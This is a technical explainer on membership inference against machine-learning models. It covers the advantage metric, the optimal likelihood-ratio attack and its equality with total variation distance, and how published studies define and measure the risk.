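# Membership inference advantage: the optimal attack, total variation distance and estimation from histograms

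## What does the membership inference advantage measure?

Membership inference is the attempt to determine, from a trained machine-learning model, whether a particular record was in its training data. The membership inference advantage measures how well an attacker does this. It equals the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, minus the share of other records that the attacker mistakes for training records. An attacker who learns nothing scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1.

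A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's predictions fit a set of example records, the training set. Each record pairs features x (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results) with the response y that the model should predict (such as a diagnosis). A record in the training set is a *member*, and a record from the same population that the developer did not train on is a *non-member*.

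### Why presence in a data set can be sensitive

Membership inference was a problem in genetics before it was one in machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that anyone who has a person's genotype can tell whether that person's DNA is in a pool of many people's DNA, even when the person supplied less than 0.1% of it. At each of up to half a million positions in the genome, they checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the allele frequencies of the pool or of a reference population, and added up the small differences. Genetic studies of disease routinely published such frequencies, partly because researchers believed that pooling hid who had taken part. After the finding, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access to the aggregate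 frequencies from studies they funded, according to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009). The NIH reopened most summary results in 2019, with an exception for sensitive studies, according to *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data*.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to trained models. Their attacker could only send a record to the model and read its prediction. To learn what predictions on members look like, they trained imitations of the target, called shadow models, on their own data, so they knew which records each one had been trained on. Against models trained on Texas hospital discharge records, the attack guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

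How much an outsider learns from a correct guess depends on who could have been in the data. If a developer trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model, trained only on cancer patients, that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. They note that membership may be harmless for a model trained on the general population.

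Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, are more sceptical. They argue that an attacker can infer a confidential attribute beyond doubt only if the training set covers the whole population, since otherwise the member might be someone else with the same known traits. But if the training set covers everyone, membership is not a secret. The argument is weakest where all members share the sensitive trait, as in the records of an addiction clinic, and they list that case as a separate route to disclosure. The advantage doesn't account for any of this, so it is the same for a model trained on cancer patients' records and one trained on images of traffic signs if an attacker does equally well against both.

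The advantage also leaves out a kind of inference that people often confuse with membership inference. If a model has learned a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anyone can use it to guess at the health of people with that trait, including people whose data the developer never held. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, because the correlation is a fact about the population. They therefore ask what the model reveals about members beyond what it reveals about anybody. The subtraction in the advantage serves the same purpose, because it cancels whatever an attacker can do equally well to members and non-members.

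### What the attacker may see

The advantage depends on how much of the model the attacker can access, so the same model can have quite different advantages for different attackers. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts the field's definitions into one format, sorts attackers by this access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, as a phone's owner does when the model runs on the phone. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the top label. A grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Anyone with the parameters can compute any output, so the best white-box attacker does at least as well as the best black-box one.

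It also matters whether a black-box attacker knows the true response y. An attacker who does can compute the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's prediction falls from the truth, such as the squared error. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is evidence of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) defines a game that gives the attacker the record and its true label. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) instead study a *blind* adversary, who sees the features and the model's output but neither the true response nor the loss. They do so partly because in many real settings nobody knows the response for most of the population, which is why people build a model to predict it. The other reason is that some large models fit their training data perfectly, so an attacker with the loss only has to check whether it is exactly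 zero to identify members. The blind adversary's advantage is a lower bound on the advantage available to attackers who know more.

### The membership experiment

To measure how well an attacker can infer membership, we must specify which cases the attacker is choosing between and how often each occurs. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) did this with a game that most later work has adopted or varied. Let D be the distribution the records come from, n the size of the training set and A the attacker's answer. One round goes as follows.

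1. Draw n records independently from D. They form the training set S. Train the model on S.
2. Flip a fair coin, with result m equal to 1 or 0.
3. If m = 1, pick one of the n records in S at random. If m = 0, draw a fresh record from D.
4. Give the attacker that record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of D. The attacker answers A = 1 ("member") or A = 0 ("non-member") and wins the round if A = m.

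The attacker's *true positive rate* is the probability of answering "member" when the record is one, Pr[A = 1 | m = 1]. The *false positive rate* is the probability of the same answer when the record is a fresh draw, Pr[A = 1 | m = 0]. Yeom and colleagues define the advantage through the probability of winning:

advantage = 2 · Pr[A = m] − 1.

The scaling puts a coin-flipper, who wins half the rounds, at 0 and a perfect player at 1. Because the coin is fair, the winning probability is the average of the success rates in the two cases:

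Pr[A = m] = ½ · (true positive rate) + ½ · (1 − false positive rate).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate.

One more rewriting is useful later on. The *false negative rate*, the share of members the attacker misses, is 1 minus the true positive rate, so

advantage = 1 − (false negative rate + false positive rate).

Suppose an attacker knows the true responses and answers "member" whenever the squared error falls below some cutoff. Over 1,000 rounds the coin lands evenly, giving 500 members and 500 fresh records. The attacker answers "member" for 310 of the members and 235 of the fresh records. The true positive rate is 0.62 and the false positive rate is 0.47, so the advantage is 0.15. Accuracy gives the same result. The attacker is right about 310 members and 265 fresh records, an accuracy of 57.5%, and 2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15. So do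 the two error rates, since 1 − (0.38 + 0.47) = 0.15. The accuracy formula also applies to published results from balanced tests, so the 70% accuracy that Shokri and colleagues reached on hospital records is an advantage of 0.4.

An advantage of 0 means that the attacker's answers are unrelated to membership. Flipping a coin gives 0, and so does always answering "member", since the true and false positive rates are then both 1. An advantage of 1 means that the attacker identifies every member and never calls a non-member a member. The advantage is negative when the attacker says "member" more often about non-members than about members. Such an attacker still has information about membership, because reversing every answer turns −0.15 into 0.15. The largest advantage any attacker can reach is therefore never below 0. It equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart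 two probability distributions are, between what the attacker sees for members and what the attacker sees for non-members.

Reported figures often involve a maximisation too. An attack usually produces a score, and the attacker answers "member" when the score is above a threshold. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes the empirical advantage to be the largest gap between the two rates over all thresholds. This version cannot be negative, because a threshold that no score exceeds gives a gap of 0. It also slightly overstates a real attacker's advantage because, as Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) remark in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, a real attacker cannot try every threshold and has to commit to one beforehand.

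The fair coin is a convention, and only the accuracy form of the advantage depends on it, because accuracy changes with how often members come up while the true and false positive rates stay the same. If only one record in ten were a member, the attacker in the example would be right 53.9% of the time, and twice the accuracy minus 1 would be 0.078 instead of 0.15. Only about one in eight of the attacker's "member" answers would be correct. Jebreel and colleagues think priors well below one half are the realistic case and use 10% in their own assessment. Salem and colleagues defend the fair coin by noting that the advantage under it is an upper bound on the advantage under any other prior, if each advantage is measured relative to guessing from the prior alone.

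### Labels that run the other way

Yeom and colleagues call the coin b and label members 0 and non-members 1, so their formula for the advantage is Pr[A = 0 | b = 0] − Pr[A = 0 | b = 1]. Many later papers use the same formula, including *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026). This report uses the notation of Tan and colleagues, who write m = 1 for a member.

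Someone who misreads one convention as the other will still get the right advantage, because exchanging 0 and 1 turns the formula into the true negative rate minus the false negative rate, which has the same value. But the mistake swaps the false positive and false negative rates, so any claim that an attack "rarely accuses a non-member" will be wrong.

### Where the non-members come from

In step 3, a non-member is a fresh draw from the whole population D, so it may coincide with a record already in S. Yeom and colleagues allow this because, if non-members had to come from outside S, an attacker could gain an advantage without looking at the model, just by knowing which records were likely to be in S. The later *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* excludes such coincidences.

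Salem and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. Half of all draws from the population produce one very common record, and the other half are spread over many rare ones. A training set of ten draws misses the common record with probability 1/2¹⁰, about one in a thousand. If non-members must come from outside the training set, the common record is therefore almost never a non-member. An attacker who ignores the model and answers "member" exactly when the common record appears has a true positive rate of one half and a false positive rate below 0.001, for an advantage of more than 0.499. Under the rule of Yeom and colleagues, the common record appears half the time for members and non-members alike, so the same attacker has an advantage of 0. Their rule makes the model the only possible source of advantage, because the record has the same distribution under m = 1 and m = 0.

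If a fresh draw is allowed to land in the training set S, the maximum advantage is slightly below 1, because an attacker who correctly identifies such a draw as a member loses the round. Yeom and colleagues put the maximum at 1 − μ, where μ is the probability that a fresh draw is in S. They expect μ to be tiny in practice, but it can be larger for small populations. With 1,000 draws from a million equally likely records, μ is about 0.001. With 1,000 draws from the 10,000 patients of a single hospital, it is about 0.095, and even an attacker with the full list of members could not get above roughly 0.905. Where records contain continuous measurements, exact repeats practically never occur, so it makes no practical difference whether fresh draws from S are allowed or excluded.

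Members and non-members also share one distribution in this experiment. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) object that this is seldom true of real training sets. A hospital, for example, trains on its own patients, while the non-members come from other regions. When they built such splits from real data, standard attacks did considerably better than under independent sampling. Ye and colleagues would count much of that gain as measurement error. They argue that if all members are red and all non-members blue, an attack can succeed through prior knowledge alone, and the audit overstates what the model leaks. The attacks that Humphries and colleagues ran had no knowledge of the splits and only queried the model, so the gain did come through the model. But it came from what the model had learned about a group, and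 an attacker who recognises the group has not necessarily detected the individual record. The gain is therefore relevant to how exposed a hospital's patients are, but the independent draws of Yeom and colleagues are a cleaner way to measure how one record's presence affects the model.

### A training procedure or one released model

Each round of the experiment uses a new training set and a new training run. The probabilities in the advantage are therefore taken over the choice of data, the randomness in training, the choice of record and any randomness in the attacker. The advantage describes a training procedure applied to a population, while a company that has released one model, trained once, may want to know about that particular model instead.

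Ye and colleagues separate four versions of the game by what stays fixed from round to round.

| What stays fixed | What each round draws afresh | What the advantage is about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training set, training randomness, record | The training procedure, averaged over records (the experiment of Yeom and colleagues) |
| The trained model | Record | One released model, averaged over records |
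| The record | The other training records, training randomness | The procedure's effect on one record, averaged over the company it keeps |
| The record and the other training records | Training randomness | One record within one particular data set |

The table has no row for one record and one released model because nothing random remains once both are fixed. The record either is or is not in the training set and the attacker's answer is either right or wrong, so a rate has no meaning. An attacker with the correct answer written down in advance would score perfectly. Defining the risk to one person therefore requires imagining that some part of the process is rerun, and the answer depends on which part.

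In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of scoring an attack on Synthpop, a program that generates synthetic data from real data. They computed both scores for each of 1,000 records from a census-based table of adults. The first score came from many data sets sampled from a larger pool, with the target record in half of them. The second came from the actual data set, with the target record either present or replaced by another and only the random seed changing otherwise. They used the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and called a record high-risk above 0.8. Of the records that were high-risk by the second score, 94% were below 0.8 by the first. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, the share was 40%.

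Part of that 94% comes from the cutoff. Across all records the typical gap between the two scores was only 0.07, and averaging over data sets pulls extreme scores inward, so few stay above 0.8. Even so, a record can be an outlier in one data set and unremarkable in another, and its owner can't tell from an average over data sets which kind the released model was trained on.

### One record or the average record

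The experiment picks a new record each round, but one can also hold the record z fixed and define its own advantage:

advantage for z = Pr[A = 1 | z, m = 1] − Pr[A = 1 | z, m = 0].

Averaging this over records drawn from D gives the overall advantage. This works only because the record has the same distribution under both values of m, which is a second benefit of drawing non-members from the whole population. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) compares the two games and identifies the averaged one with the experiment of Yeom and colleagues.

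The average advantage can be small even when a few records are at high risk. If 1% of records have an advantage of 0.9 and the other 99% have 0.01, the average is about 0.02. Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in seven clinical data sets, where attacks barely beat guessing in aggregate but succeeded almost perfectly against a few patients. Salem and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing the target record. Drawing it at random gives the average-case risk, specifying it from outside gives the risk to that individual, and letting the attacker pick the most favourable target gives something close to the worst case.

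In the averaged experiment, it does not matter whether the attacker's record is chosen before or after training. Yeom and colleagues train first and then choose a record. Salem and colleagues rewrite the experiment so that the coin decides which of two records, both drawn from D, joins n − 1 others in training, while the attacker always receives the same one of the two. The coin, the model and the attacker's record have exactly the same joint distribution in both versions. Researchers can therefore estimate an advantage by *resampling*, that is, by drawing new training sets and retraining with one target record put in or left out. Humphries and colleagues object to letting the coin decide whether a fixed record goes into training, at least when the attacker knows all the other training records, because a real data owner trains once and membership is then a property of the record and not of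 the model.

### What the attacker knows about the other records, and what replaces the target

In the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, the attacker knows the population but none of the other n − 1 members. A much stronger attacker knows them all and is unsure only about the target. Differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one record may change the distribution of a procedure's output, assumes this stronger attacker. Humphries and colleagues say that this attacker is often unrealistically strong. Still, the extra knowledge can help a lot. When Guépin and colleagues gave their attacker the rest of the actual data set, the mean area under the ROC curve rose from 0.601 to 0.792.

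The definition must also specify what the model trained on when the target was absent. Under the *add* convention (also known as add/remove), the training set is one record smaller. Under the *replace* convention, another record takes the target's place, so the size stays the same. The fixed-record games of Ye and colleagues use the add convention. The strong-attacker experiment that Humphries and colleagues describe uses the replace convention, and its attacker knows both candidates.

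Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, double an upper bound for the add convention to get one for the replace convention. This works because replacing z with z′ takes two steps, removing z and then adding z′, and each step contributes at most the add-convention advantage. Doubling turns a bound of 0.3 into 0.6, but it turns a bound of 0.6 into 1.2, which is uninformative because the advantage cannot exceed 1.

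Salem and colleagues, by contrast, say that changing the training set's size by one record usually makes no significant difference. The two statements are compatible because they concern different attackers. An attacker who knows both z and z′ can look for traces of either one in the model, and the two effects can add up. In the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, the attacker never sees the substitute, which is a random draw from the population. The conventions then differ only in whether a model trained without z is trained on n or n − 1 random records, which hardly matters for a large training set.

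## Why is comparing likelihoods the best attack, and why does its advantage equal total variation distance?

Let o be everything the attacker can see about one fixed record after training, such as the model's prediction for its features. This output is random because the other training records and the training run are random. If the developer trained on the record, o follows the member output distribution P1. Otherwise, it follows the non-member output distribution P0. The attacker sees a single draw and must decide which distribution it came from.

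### The best set of outputs

Suppose that the output can take only finitely many values, and that the attacker never answers at random. The attack then amounts to a set R of outputs to which the attacker answers "member". The true positive rate is the probability that a member's output falls in R, and the false positive rate is the probability that a non-member's output does. The advantage is therefore

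advantage = P1(R) − P0(R) = the sum of P1(o) − P0(o) over all outputs o in R.

Each output o in R adds P1(o) − P0(o) to the total, regardless of what else R contains. The total is therefore largest when R includes every output with a positive difference and none with a negative one. Outputs with a difference of zero can be included or left out. The difference is positive when the *likelihood ratio* P1(o)/P0(o) is above 1, so the optimal adversary answers "member" when the output is more probable for a member than for a non-member.

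Take a model that reports low, medium or high confidence in its prediction.

| Output | Members, P1 | Non-members, P0 | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1/3 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3/4 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 2 |

An attacker chooses which outputs to answer "member" to, so three outputs give eight possible attacks. Answering "member" only to high confidence gives an advantage of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Adding medium confidence lowers the advantage to 0.2, while adding low confidence instead lowers it to 0.1. Always answering "member" gives an advantage of 0, as does never answering it. The other three attacks don't answer "member" to high confidence, and their advantages are negative.

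If the output is a continuous quantity, such as a predicted blood pressure, P1 and P0 are densities and an integral replaces the sum. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows P1 and P0 exactly, which real attackers don't. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* calls the exact test intractable for this reason, and its attack uses shadow models to estimate simplified versions of the two distributions. The optimal advantage is therefore an upper bound for every attack that observes the same information about the model. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that one failed attack is weak evidence that this bound is low. They add that the bound must exclude attacks that depend on the training set, because an attack that contained a list of the members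 would always succeed.

### Three ways to write the distance

The largest advantage is the *total variation distance* between P1 and P0. There are three common formulas for it:

1. the largest difference |P1(B) − P0(B)| over all events B, where an event is any set of outputs;
2. the sum of P1(o) − P0(o) over the outputs where it is positive;
3. half the sum of |P1(o) − P0(o)| over all outputs.

The proof above gave the second formula. The other two follow because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the differences P1(o) − P0(o) add up to 0. If the positive differences add up to d, the negative ones add up to −d. The difference in any event's probability is therefore between −d and d, and it equals d for the set of outputs with positive differences, which gives the first formula. The absolute differences add up to 2d, which gives the third. In the example, the only positive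 difference is 0.3, the negative ones add up to −0.3, and half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 is 0.3.

Shantanam (2010), in lecture notes from Dana Randall's course on Markov chains, draws the two distributions as curves that each have an area of 1 beneath them. The area between the curves where the first is higher therefore equals the area between them where the second is higher, and either area is the total variation distance.

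The same picture gives the smallest possible error. The curves overlap in an area of 1 − d, which is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of P1(o) and P0(o). With a fair coin, the optimal adversary is wrong about an output with half that smaller probability, so

smallest error = (1 − total variation distance) / 2.

In the example, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the smallest error is 0.35 and the best accuracy is 0.65.

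### Why random answers don't help

An attacker could also randomize, answering "member" to output o with probability q(o). The advantage is then the sum of q(o) · [P1(o) − P0(o)] over all outputs. This sum is largest when q(o) is 1 wherever the difference is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. If the attacker in the example also answers "member" to half of the medium-confidence outputs, the advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

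Mahloujifar and colleagues get the same result by averaging. An attacker who picks a deterministic rule at random has the average advantage of those rules, which cannot exceed the advantage of the best one.

### Bayes' rule and other priors

The cut-off of 1 also follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability that the record is a member before the attacker sees the output. After the attacker sees o, the odds of membership are

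[π / (1 − π)] · [P1(o) / P0(o)].

An attacker who wants to be right as often as possible answers "member" when these odds exceed 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π. With a fair coin, this cut-off is 1. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, prove that this attack is optimal by observing that it is the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible. They use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so their cut-off is 0.

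If only one record in ten is a member, the cut-off that maximises accuracy rises to 9. No output in the example has a ratio above 2, so the most accurate attacker always answers "non-member" and is right 90% of the time. This attacker has an advantage of 0, while one who keeps the cut-off at 1 has an advantage of 0.3 despite being right only 69% of the time. The true and false positive rates do not depend on the prior, so a cut-off of 1 maximises their difference for any prior.

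Aubinais and colleagues generalise this by letting a correctly identified member count w times as much as a correctly identified non-member. The best cut-off becomes (1 − π)/(wπ). They rescale the best achievable score so that 0 means no better than always giving the same answer and 1 means perfect. When the cut-off is 1, the rescaled score equals the total variation distance. In the example with one member in ten, the rescaled score is 0 if w = 1 and 0.3 if w = 9. Someone who says a model leaks nothing "under a realistic prior" may therefore be describing the same P1 and P0 as someone who reports an advantage of 0.3.

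### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The *Neyman-Pearson lemma* (1933) is a related result about tests whose false positive rate must stay below a given limit. Among these, the test with the highest true positive rate again uses a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but the cut-off depends on the limit.

Adding output o to the set R raises the false positive rate by P0(o) and the true positive rate by P1(o), so the likelihood ratio P1(o)/P0(o) is the gain in true positive rate per unit of false positive rate. The attacker should add outputs in decreasing order of this ratio until the false positive rate reaches the limit. In the example, a limit of 0.3 lets the attacker include high confidence, and a limit of 0.7 lets the attacker include medium confidence too.

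If the false positive rate can be at most 0.1, always answering "member" on any one output would exceed the limit. The attacker can still answer "member" on a random third of high-confidence outputs, for a true positive rate of 0.2. So randomness can help an attacker who has to meet a fixed false positive rate, even though it can't raise the maximum advantage.

An attacker who maximises the advantage has no fixed limit on the false positive rate, but each increase in it lowers the advantage by the same amount. The attacker should therefore guess "member" for exactly those outputs whose likelihood ratio, member to non-member, is above 1. This makes the maximum advantage correspond to one point on the curve of optimal tests. The full curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate for each false positive rate, is the trade-off function used to describe differential privacy.

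### From one record to the whole population

In the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, the attacker receives a different record each round. Proposition 3.1 of Tan and colleagues covers this case for the blind adversary, who sees the features x₀ and the model's prediction ŷ₀. According to the proposition, the best attack answers "member" when

P(ŷ₀ | m = 1, x₀) > P(ŷ₀ | m = 0, x₀).

Because x₀ has the same distribution for members and non-members, the overall advantage is the average of the advantages for each x₀. The attacker sees x₀ and can choose a different set of outputs for each value, so it can maximize each advantage separately. The largest advantage for a given x₀ is the total variation distance for that x₀, so the largest overall advantage is the average of these distances.

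This gives the formula

optimal advantage = the average over x₀ of the total variation distance between P1(· | x₀) and P0(· | x₀).

The total variation distance has to be computed for each kind of record before averaging, because averaging the distributions first can cancel the differences between members and non-members. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and there are two equally common kinds of record. Training on a record raises its probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8 if it is of the first kind, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 if it is of the second. The distance is 0.3 for each kind, so the optimal advantage is 0.3. But if someone pools the predictions without noting each record's kind, members and non-members both get "yes" half the time, and the distance between the pooled distributions is 0.

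The last step of the proof contains a misprint. It subtracts the likelihood under m = 1 from itself, but the second term should have m = 0. Tan and colleagues also call P1 and P0 "posterior distributions", but they are usually called likelihoods, because they give the probability of the output given membership. A posterior is the probability of membership given the output. The result still holds because comparing likelihoods and comparing posteriors give the same answer with a fair coin, though the answers can differ with any other prior.

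Azize and Basu show that when the record itself is random, the likelihood ratio for the record and output together is the product of two factors. The first is the likelihood ratio for the output given the record, and the second is the record's probability among members divided by its probability among non-members. The second factor is 1 in the experiment of Yeom and colleagues. In the hospital example of Humphries and colleagues, members and non-members come from different regions, so the second factor is not 1 and an attacker can gain an advantage from the features alone.

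The split by record also holds for an attacker who has all the parameters. Aubinais and colleagues prove this for any prior, and describe the optimal advantage as a distance between the joint distribution of the trained parameters with a record from their training set and their joint distribution with an unrelated record. The advantage therefore measures how strongly the trained model depends on any single training record.

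### Cut-offs on the likelihood ratio and on a raw score

Papers use "threshold" both for a cut-off on the likelihood ratio and for a cut-off on a raw score such as the loss. A cut-off on the likelihood ratio is always optimal, but a cut-off on a raw score may not be.

The best advantage from a one-sided cut-off on a score is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a score at or below each value. This gap is called the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*. Restricting the events in the first formula for the total variation distance to "the score is at most t" and "the score is above t" gives this distance, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance.

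A one-sided cut-off on the score can have a much smaller advantage than the optimal attack. Let the score take the values 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for members and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for non-members. The likelihood ratios are 2, 1/3 and 2, so the optimal adversary answers "member" to scores of 1 and 3, for an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A one-sided cut-off can select 1 or 3 alone, or either of them together with 2, and its best advantage is 0.2.

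Such patterns occur in the linear regression model of Tan and colleagues and in a similar model in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023). In both, predictions follow a normal distribution centred on zero for members and non-members, and only the spread differs. The best attack uses cut-offs on both sides of zero. By symmetry, each side contributes half the advantage, so a one-sided cut-off reaches exactly half the total variation distance.

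In other cases, a one-sided cut-off loses little advantage. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) models members' confidence scores as higher on average and less spread out than non-members'. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for non-members and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for members. The likelihood ratio is above 1 only between about 0.38 and 2.29, so the optimal adversary guesses "non-member" even for scores above 2.29. Such scores are rare, so the best one-sided cut-off has an advantage of about 0.541, compared with 0.547 for the optimal adversary.

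A cut-off on the raw score is equivalent to one on the likelihood ratio when the ratio never falls as the score rises, a property called a *monotone likelihood ratio* (if members tend to have low scores, as with the loss, the ratio must never rise). The outputs with a ratio above any level are then exactly the scores above some value, so a cut-off on the raw score is optimal at every false positive rate. The confidence example has this property, since its ratios rise from 1/3 to 3/4 to 2. To maximise the advantage alone, it is enough that the ratio crosses 1 only once.

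Even if the ratio is monotone for every record, using the same cut-off for all records can waste most of the signal. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* observes that models fit some examples more easily than others. Suppose half of all records are easy, with a loss of 0.1 as members and 0.2 as non-members, and half are hard, with a loss of 1 as members and 2 as non-members. An attacker with a separate cut-off for each kind of record makes no mistakes. A single cut-off at 0.15 separates the easy records but labels all the hard ones non-members, while a single cut-off at 1.5 separates the hard records but labels all the easy ones members. Either single cut-off gives an advantage of 0.5.

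### Processing the output cannot raise the distance

If the attacker sees only g(o), some function of the output o, the total variation distance between the two distributions of g(o) is at most the distance between P1 and P0. This *data-processing rule* holds because an attacker who has o can compute g(o) and run any attack that uses it. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the two distances are equal if g is reversible.

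Under this rule, white-box attackers rank above black-box attackers. The rule also applies to statistics computed from the output. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* is limited to tests that depend on the model only through one confidence score. Its likelihood ratio is optimal among those tests, but an attacker who uses more of the output might do better.

How much processing reduces the distance depends on which outputs it merges. If the model in the confidence example reported medium and high confidence as one category, members would have probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and non-members (0.3, 0.7), and the distance would drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Merging low and medium confidence leaves the distance at 0.3, because both have likelihood ratios below 1 and the optimal adversary guesses "non-member" for both. A histogram with wide bins can therefore hide some of the distance if a bin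 contains outputs with ratios both above and below 1.

### Extra knowledge cannot lower the average distance

Suppose the attacker also learns a fact k whose distribution is the same whether or not the target is a member. The attacker can use a different set of outputs for each value of k, so the optimal advantage becomes the average over k of the distance between P1(· | k) and P0(· | k). This average is at least as large as the distance without k, because the attacker can ignore k. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states the general rule as "conditioning increases divergence", where a divergence is any measure of difference between distributions that obeys the data-processing rule.

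The record itself was an example of such knowledge. With the yes-or-no model, an attacker who saw only the prediction had an advantage of 0, and an attacker who also knew the kind of record had an advantage of 0.3. The other training records are another example, because they are independent of the coin that decides whether the target is in the training set. An attacker who knows all of them is therefore at least as strong on average as one who knows only the population.

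The rule applies to the average over k, so the distance can still fall for a particular value of k. If the distance is 0.6 for half the values and 0 for the other half, an attacker who learns that k is in the second half knows that the output is useless. The rule also requires k to be independent of membership. A leaked patient list is not, and an attacker who has one can infer membership without the model.

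### When is the loss enough?

An attacker with the whole model has, in principle, to compare the probabilities of millions of parameter values with and without the target record. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, found an assumption under which all this reduces to one number, the loss on the target record. They assume that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to

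exp(−(total loss of θ on the training set) / T).

The temperature T controls how random training is. At T = 1, the parameters follow their Bayesian posterior distribution, and in the limit as T approaches 0, training always returns the parameters with the lowest loss.

To see how the parameters drop out, hold the other training records fixed and let p(θ) be the density of the parameters after training on those alone. Adding the target record z multiplies this density by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on z. The result has to be divided by a constant c(z) to make it integrate to 1 again, and c(z) is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained without z. The likelihood ratio is therefore

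P1(θ) / P0(θ) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / c(z).

The density p(θ) cancels, so the ratio depends on the parameters only through the loss on z. It exceeds 1 when that loss is below τ(z) = −T · log c(z). Sablayrolles and colleagues describe τ(z) as the typical loss on z of models that were not trained on it.

For example, suppose T = 1 and models trained without z have a loss of 1 or 3 on it, each with probability 0.5. Then c(z) is about 0.209 and τ(z) is about 1.57, which is lower than the average loss of 2. The likelihood ratio is about 1.76 for a loss of 1 and about 0.24 for a loss of 3. Training on z raises the probability of the lower loss from 0.5 to about 0.88, so the total variation distance is about 0.38.

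Under this assumption the likelihood ratio is monotone in the loss for each record, so an attacker who knows the loss and the cut-off τ(z) does as well as one who has the model's parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that black-box attacks are as good as white-box ones. However, τ(z) still differs between records. They proposed one attack that estimates it for each record and a cruder one that uses a single cut-off for all records, as Yeom and colleagues had done.

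Their conclusion needs a further condition if the attacker does not know the other training records. The attacker then has to average over the possible sets of other records, and the trained model is evidence about which set was used. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) write out this average, including its dependence on the model, in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*. The optimal attack can then depend on the parameters through more than the loss on z, unless the typical loss on z is the same whatever the other records were. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume this as an approximation to get attacks that they can run.

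Lassila and colleagues also report that the 2019 attacks do worse than later ones. Their own version estimates c(z) by averaging exp(−ℓ) over shadow models, and it matches or beats the attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with less computation. The theorem has been useful for designing attacks even though its assumptions are idealised. The theorem does not apply unchanged to networks trained on graphs, where a record's presence also changes the predictions for its neighbours. Lassila and colleagues show that the best attack on these networks must also use the neighbours' losses.

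Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object to the exponential formula itself. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on small random batches of records. The formula applies to a variant that adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, whereas ordinary training takes larger steps and stops after finitely many. Suri et al. derive an approximate likelihood ratio for ordinary training near a minimum of the loss. The ratio depends on the gradient of the loss on the target and the curvature of the loss around the minimum. An attacker needs the parameters to compute these.

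They turned this formula into a white-box attack and compared it with the black-box attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The white-box attack had a higher area under the ROC curve on shopping records (0.703 against 0.644) and images of clothing (0.594 against 0.578). The black-box attack did better on handwritten digits, with 0.568 against 0.542 for the white-box attack.

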